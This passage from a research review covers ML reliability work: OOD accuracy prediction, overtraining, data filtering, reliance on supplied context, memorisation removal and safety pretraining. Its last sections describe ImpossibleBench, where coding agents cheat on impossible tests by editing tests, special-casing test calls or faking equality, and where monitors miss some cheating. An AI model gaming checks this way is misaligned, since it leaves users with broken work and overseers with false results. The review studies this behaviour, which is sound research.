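Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch up. Suppose the slope $a$ is 0.9 and the intercept $b$ is $-0.5$. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28, so the line gives $0.9\times1.28-0.5=0.65$. Converting back gives an OOD accuracy of about 74%.

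Nearest-neighbour methods, deep networks and models trained on different amounts of data all fell on the same line relating in-distribution (ID) accuracy to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Pretrained models sometimes followed a different line. Kumar and colleagues' results show that the difference can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two methods, since full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing ID but less accurate OOD.

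Finding $a$ and $b$ from accuracies still requires OOD labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removes that need by measuring how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong. It found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of ID inputs and 84% of OOD inputs, and another pair on 80% and 60%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about $-0.5$. The developer can then apply this line to each model's ID accuracy to estimate its OOD accuracy without any OOD labels. A more accurate version of the method also uses each model's own OOD agreement with the others.

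This pattern has been observed in neural networks but not proved. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines differ. On seven of the eight shifts where the pattern held, the mean error was between 0.3 and 2.1 percentage points; on the eighth it was 3.9. Saved versions from a single training run can replace separately trained models, but the errors are somewhat larger.

The method's error rose to about 5 points on two shifts where accuracy follows no clear line. One of them, Camelyon17, involves detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy on it had OOD accuracy anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. This is close to Raghunathan's example of a medical model that fails at a new hospital. The developer can tell that the method may be unreliable here, because agreement on Camelyon17 doesn't follow a line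 either.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a more dangerous error. Agreement between models overestimates their out-of-distribution accuracy when they rely on spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In 2020, Sagawa, Raghunathan, Koh and Liang reported that enlarging a model can worsen its accuracy on the minority of cases where such a cue is misleading, even while its average accuracy improves.

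Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to make the same OOD mistakes, so they agree too much. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), also from Raghunathan's group, tested three ways to make the copies differ: random heads, shuffled training data and different subsets of the data. Only random heads reliably made agreement follow the same line as accuracy. With CLIP on corrupted images, the average error in predicted accuracy was 15% of the true accuracy with random heads and more than 35% with either of the other methods.

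For text classification and question answering, the team could also mix copies of different pretrained models, and errors stayed below 7% of the true value. On images, errors reached 18%, even after the team excluded shifts where agreement didn't follow a line. The method was unreliable for pretrained models without fine-tuning, and the team did not test it on long written answers, which are now a main use of language models.

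### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

According to the distortion theory, better pretrained features should be disturbed less. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can also make a model easier to damage. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on one common dataset, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the other on instruction following and about 2% lower on general benchmarks. Its overall performance fell to that of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

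Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the loss was only 2 or 3%. Still, the last 700 billion tokens made the final model worse. The effect also depended on the task. When the team trained the models to handle images, the longest-trained version was still the best at the new task but lost more of its general ability.

The proposed cause is that models become more sensitive to parameter changes as pretraining continues. To isolate this effect, the team pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm after longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Longer pretraining at first improves the model more than the added sensitivity harms it, but eventually the harm outweighs the improvement.

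A linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But if noise of variance $\gamma^2$ is then added to the weights of a network with $d$ inputs and outputs, having learned the pattern also adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the loss. With $2d\gamma^2=0.2$, learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds back 0.10, so the network still benefits. Learning a pattern of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds back 0.02, so the network would do better to stop before learning it.

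Fine-tuning can make a language model seem to forget skills it still has. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2023 that some seemingly forgotten skills return when the prompt looks less like the fine-tuning data, for example when it is translated into another language.

Other teams have partly reproduced the overtraining result. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that out-of-distribution loss after fine-tuning levelled off or rose slightly with longer pretraining. However, models fine-tuned from later checkpoints were about equally good at chat, so the paper did not reproduce the drop on the fine-tuning task itself. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), longer pretraining sometimes made OLMo models less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems, but it made small vision models more stable.

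The main dispute is over the learning rate. Fine-tuning at a lower rate does less damage, but Springer and colleagues found that it can also leave the model worse at the new task. Whether overtraining appears therefore depends on how quickly the best rate falls as pretraining gets longer. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models with the same training loss and found that those trained at lower rates had forgotten less. They advise using the lowest rate that does not hurt the new task.

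They also blame the learning rate schedule in pretraining, which on this view matters more than the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end. In a valley of curvature $h$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$, so training is unstable where $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Lowering $\eta$ lets the model settle in a sharper valley, where later changes to its weights do more harm. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the rate constant and then lowered it, forgetting jumped when they started lowering it.

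The evidence for this is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, and results from Springer and colleagues' small models complicate it. Springer's team lowered the learning rate to zero for all of these models, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. But a longer run on the same schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low rates.

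Both explanations suggest that developers can reduce the problem. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for never lowering the learning rate during pretraining, and its tests include one-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) kept pretraining the same and reduced the degradation by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss. Mixing some pretraining data into fine-tuning also reduced it. Like the CLIP result, this suggests that an abrupt change of objective causes part of the harm.

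It is less clear whether overtraining affects large models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, at up to 3 trillion tokens, and most of Rofin and colleagues' experiments used models with one to three billion parameters. In OLMo-1B the decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. If that ratio held for larger models, which is untested, a model with eight billion parameters would reach the threshold at 20 trillion tokens, more than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama-3-8B.

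## Training data and reliability as a safety problem

Developers who run out of good training data must repeat it or add poorer data if they want to train for longer. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues, including Raghunathan, worked out when each choice is better. They studied models like CLIP, which train on image-caption pairs from the web. Developers usually rank these pairs by quality and keep a fixed share, however long they plan to train.

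A simplified example shows why keeping a fixed share of the data can be a mistake. Suppose ten good items are worth 1 each, ten poorer ones are worth 0.6 each, and each repeat of an item is worth half as much as its previous use. With 40 training steps, a developer can use the good items four times, for a total of $10\times(1+0.5+0.25+0.125)=18.75$, or all twenty items twice, for $10\times1.5+10\times0.9=24$. With only 10 steps, using each good item once is best.

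The real law applies this decay to an exponent. It starts from a standard formula for a model's error $y$ after training on $n$ samples:

$$y=an^{b}+d$$

Here $d$ is the error that no amount of data removes, $a$ sets the scale, and $b$ is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. In the team's experiments $b$ was $-0.18$ for the best tenth of the data and $-0.10$ for the fourth-best tenth. Doubling the number of fresh samples therefore removes about 12% of the reducible error with the best data and about 7% with the poorer data. Repetition weakens the exponent. On pass $k+1$ through the same data it is

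$$b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where the half-life $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the data's usefulness. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than fresh data from the fourth tenth.

The team started with 128 million image-caption pairs and trained models on 32 million to 640 million samples, counting repeats. One popular filter keeps about 10% of the pairs. At 128 million samples, this filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points over no filtering. Beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, unfiltered data produced the better model.

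The team used the constants for each tenth to predict how mixtures would perform without training on them. The predicted best choice for ImageNet accuracy was the top 10% of the data up to 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Models actually trained on the mixtures followed the same pattern. However, the team used only one batch size and does not know whether the constants would hold for a pool 100 times as large.

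The team ranked the data with T-MARS, a filter that several members had published in 2023. It hides any text in an image before scoring how well the image matches its caption, because many web images match their captions only through the words printed in them.

### When a model relies less on what it is given

The mix of examples also matters in instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests. Goyal, Baek and colleagues, including Raghunathan, found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025) that as instruction tuning proceeds, the model's reliance on a document the user provides rises at first and then falls. Instruction tuning would be expected to increase this reliance, because users often give such a model a document and ask about it.

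Raghunathan and her coauthors tested whether language models follow supplied text that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. One test used biographies of 500 real people with details swapped, and another used 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. In a third, the model was told to give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as "absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy". Across these tests, Meta's Llama2-7B followed the supplied text about 30% of the time before instruction tuning. This rose to 60% early in tuning and then fell to about 35%, while average scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. The same rise and fall appeared with two other models and two other tuning datasets.

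Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline by removing examples from the tuning data. Removing those that mentioned countries or capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model was not simply memorising new facts that clashed with the test. Keeping only examples that came with a supporting text did not stop it either. The decline almost disappeared when they also removed the quarter of those examples that the model could answer most easily without the text.

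Such examples teach the model to use its memory, but only late in training. Each example pushes up the score of its right answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.05 for questions that need the text and 0.6 for questions that memory can also answer. The pushes are then 0.95 and 0.4, so training mostly teaches the model to read the text. Once it reads well, $p$ might be 0.98 and 0.8. The pushes are now 0.02 and 0.2, and the easiest way to improve further on the second kind of question is to rely on memory. The team proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer network.

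The remedies they tried have drawbacks. Adding examples with false supporting texts helped on the biographies but not on the sayings, and it cut accuracy on an ordinary reading-comprehension test from 76% to 62%.

Raghunathan proposes using the effect as a warning sign. According to Schmidt Sciences, developers can track whether a model still follows the user's text when that text conflicts with the model's built-in knowledge. A steady decline in this behavior while benchmark scores improve would suggest that the model is becoming less adaptable.

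Other groups have found related declines. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, report that instruction tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied text, and link the loss to the chat format. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the untuned versions generally followed contradicting text at least as often. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its tuned version followed such text 18.1% more often.

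But a decline in reliance on the supplied text isn't always a fault. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims in two forms. When the claim was a single bare sentence, Llama-3.2-3B accepted it 67.5% of the time before instruction tuning and 26.3% after. When a longer passage supported the same claim, the figures were 98.3% and 95.4%. Rejecting an unsupported falsehood is sensible, so a developer who tracked only the bare claims might raise a false alarm. Scepticism towards bare claims can't explain everything Goyal's team saw, because reliance on the longer passages in their tests also fell. Developers would get a better warning sign by also testing true updates, such as a company's new address, which a good model should accept.

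### Can developers repair a model after training?

In the abstract of her Princeton talk, Raghunathan says that repairs made after training fail because standard training "entangles all learned information in the same neurons". Her main evidence is about memorised text, which can expose private or copyrighted material.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. They used two existing methods to find the neurons that stored the repeated stories, and switched those neurons off. This removed only part of the memorised text and made the model worse at predicting new stories. They attribute the damage to the model memorising natural stories partly with the neurons it uses for language in general. In a simplified linear model, they proved that ordinary training does not arrive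 at a solution that separates memorisation from general language ability.

One fix the team tried was to reserve some neurons for repeated text and let that text change only those. The model was worse overall because the other neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. The other neurons also came to depend on the reserved ones, so removing the reserved neurons did further damage.

Memorization Sinks avoids both problems by giving each text its own combination of reserved neurons. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, using the proportions from the team's small experiments, 700 would be active for every text and 300 would be reserved. The text's identification number selects the same 90 of the 300 each time the text appears. The 700 shared neurons learn from every text, but training on other texts keeps overwriting what they memorise about any one text. The 90 are off for most other texts,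 so memorised details build up there. Because each reserved neuron is usually off, the shared neurons can't come to depend on it. After training, the developer deletes all 300.

The largest test used a 360-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 billion. Deleting the reserved neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new text about as well as ordinary models. This is a proof of concept, because the larger model was trained on little more than one token per parameter, while OLMo-1B was trained on thousands. The method also depends on recognising repeats of a text. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identification numbers but worked much less well with errors in 50%. The team has not tested it against attackers who try to extract the text.

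These results support a narrower claim than the one in the talk. They concern word-for-word memorisation, and even there the overlap was not total. One existing method effectively removed memorised material when it consisted of random strings of tokens instead of stories. Some repairs also don't need to change neurons. In Raghunathan's own work on jailbreaking, a filter added after training enforced a clear rule perfectly.

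In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to reduce harmful output. Raghunathan is not an author, though several of her collaborators are. The team rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons, and put a warning tag in harmful text. A decoding method called SafeBeam then steers the model away from continuations that make the tag likely. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded at three stages.

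| | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After safety tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After further tuning on school mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

Safety tuning, a repair made after pretraining, accounts for the largest reduction. It cut the standard model's rate by 42.5 points, while changing the pretraining data cut it by 15.3 and adding SafeBeam brought that to 32.5. (The comparison is rough, because the first row uses unfinished harmful texts and the others use direct requests.)

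The last row supports Raghunathan, since harmless mathematics training undid most of the repair. But it did so in all three columns, with the rate returning to 88% of its original level in the standard model, 80% after safety pretraining and 72% with SafeBeam. Safety pretraining therefore helped mainly by lowering the level the model returned to. Maini and colleagues conclude that safety tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them. Their experiment shows that the repair is fragile, but it doesn't test whether shared neurons are the reason.

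Removing harmful text altogether did not help. After the mathematics tuning, attacks succeeded 43.8% of the time against a model trained only on the safest data, compared with 38.8% against the standard model. The timing of the warning tag mattered more. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against models that learned the tag in pretraining, and about 30% of the time against those that learned it only in fine-tuning.

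Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, another paper without Raghunathan, varied when these changes began. With SafeBeam, including them from the start usually worked best. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models before any fine-tuning, and starting after 20% held up best after the mathematics tuning. However, the models in the later-start runs had seen only safe text before the changes began, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer can repair a model that has already learned from harmful text.

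Developers can use both approaches. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to pretraining to improve a model's behaviour, and describes this method as complementary to later training.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Reliability overlaps most clearly with safety in Raghunathan's work on cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave AI coding agents tasks with unit tests that no honest solution can pass. Unit tests are short programs that compare code's output with the expected answer. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests. In "one-off" tasks, one expected answer is wrong, while in "conflicting" tasks, two tests require different answers, such as 4 and 5, for the same input.

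The instructions told the agent to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. This avoids the usual need for a person or another model to judge whether a solution is honest.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks drawn from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and on 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of shorter programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 also created an object that counted as equal to any text it was compared with.

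More capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting puzzles, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent flag a problem and quit cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though this reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where some accepted an agent's claim that its change preserved compatibility with older software.

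The SWE-bench rates are less exact than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark and excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken in unintended ways.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave the benchmark's puzzles to 20,111 agents from six frontier models in 17 experiments. Other tests give mixed evidence on how cheating relates to capability in 2026 models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined low cheating with high win rates across 21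 games. A model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK's AI Security Institute says that training methods substantially affect cheating and that capability alone does not explain it.

### What a reliability view can miss

Cheating is a strong reason to treat reliability as a safety problem. Developers use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and METR's two answers show how far cheating can distort those results. Cheating can also cause harm outside the test. *CheatBench* (2026), which found that frontier models still cheat often, cites an incident in which AI compromised research infrastructure and then breached a separate company. Reward gaming, the pursuit of a high score by unintended means, contributed to the incident. Such failures can happen without an attacker, and Raghunathan's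 method of studying failures in controlled settings applies to them too.

The main objection is that a model can be reliable and still pursue the wrong goal. An agent meant to make customers happier might instead learn to raise survey scores, and do so equally well in every country and however a manager phrases the request. It would score well on measures of consistency and of accuracy under distribution shift if they used the survey as their standard. Making it more robust would make it better at the wrong task. Raghunathan's wider definition of reliability also counts false and toxic output as failures, but this agent need not produce either.

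ImpossibleBench partly answers the objection, because it detects capable agents doing something other than what the user asked. This works because the researchers knew where passing the tests would conflict with following the description, and built every task around that conflict. They would not know how to build such a test for a goal that nobody has thought of. A model that could recognise these tests might also behave well only during them.

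The benchmark doesn't show what goal an agent has. If GPT-5 had a fixed aim of passing tests by any means, rewording the instructions should not have cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. Much of the cheating under looser instructions may come from uncertainty about what the user wants, which clearer instructions can fix. That explanation fits the 54% cheating rate on SWE-bench less well, because the instructions there were already strict.
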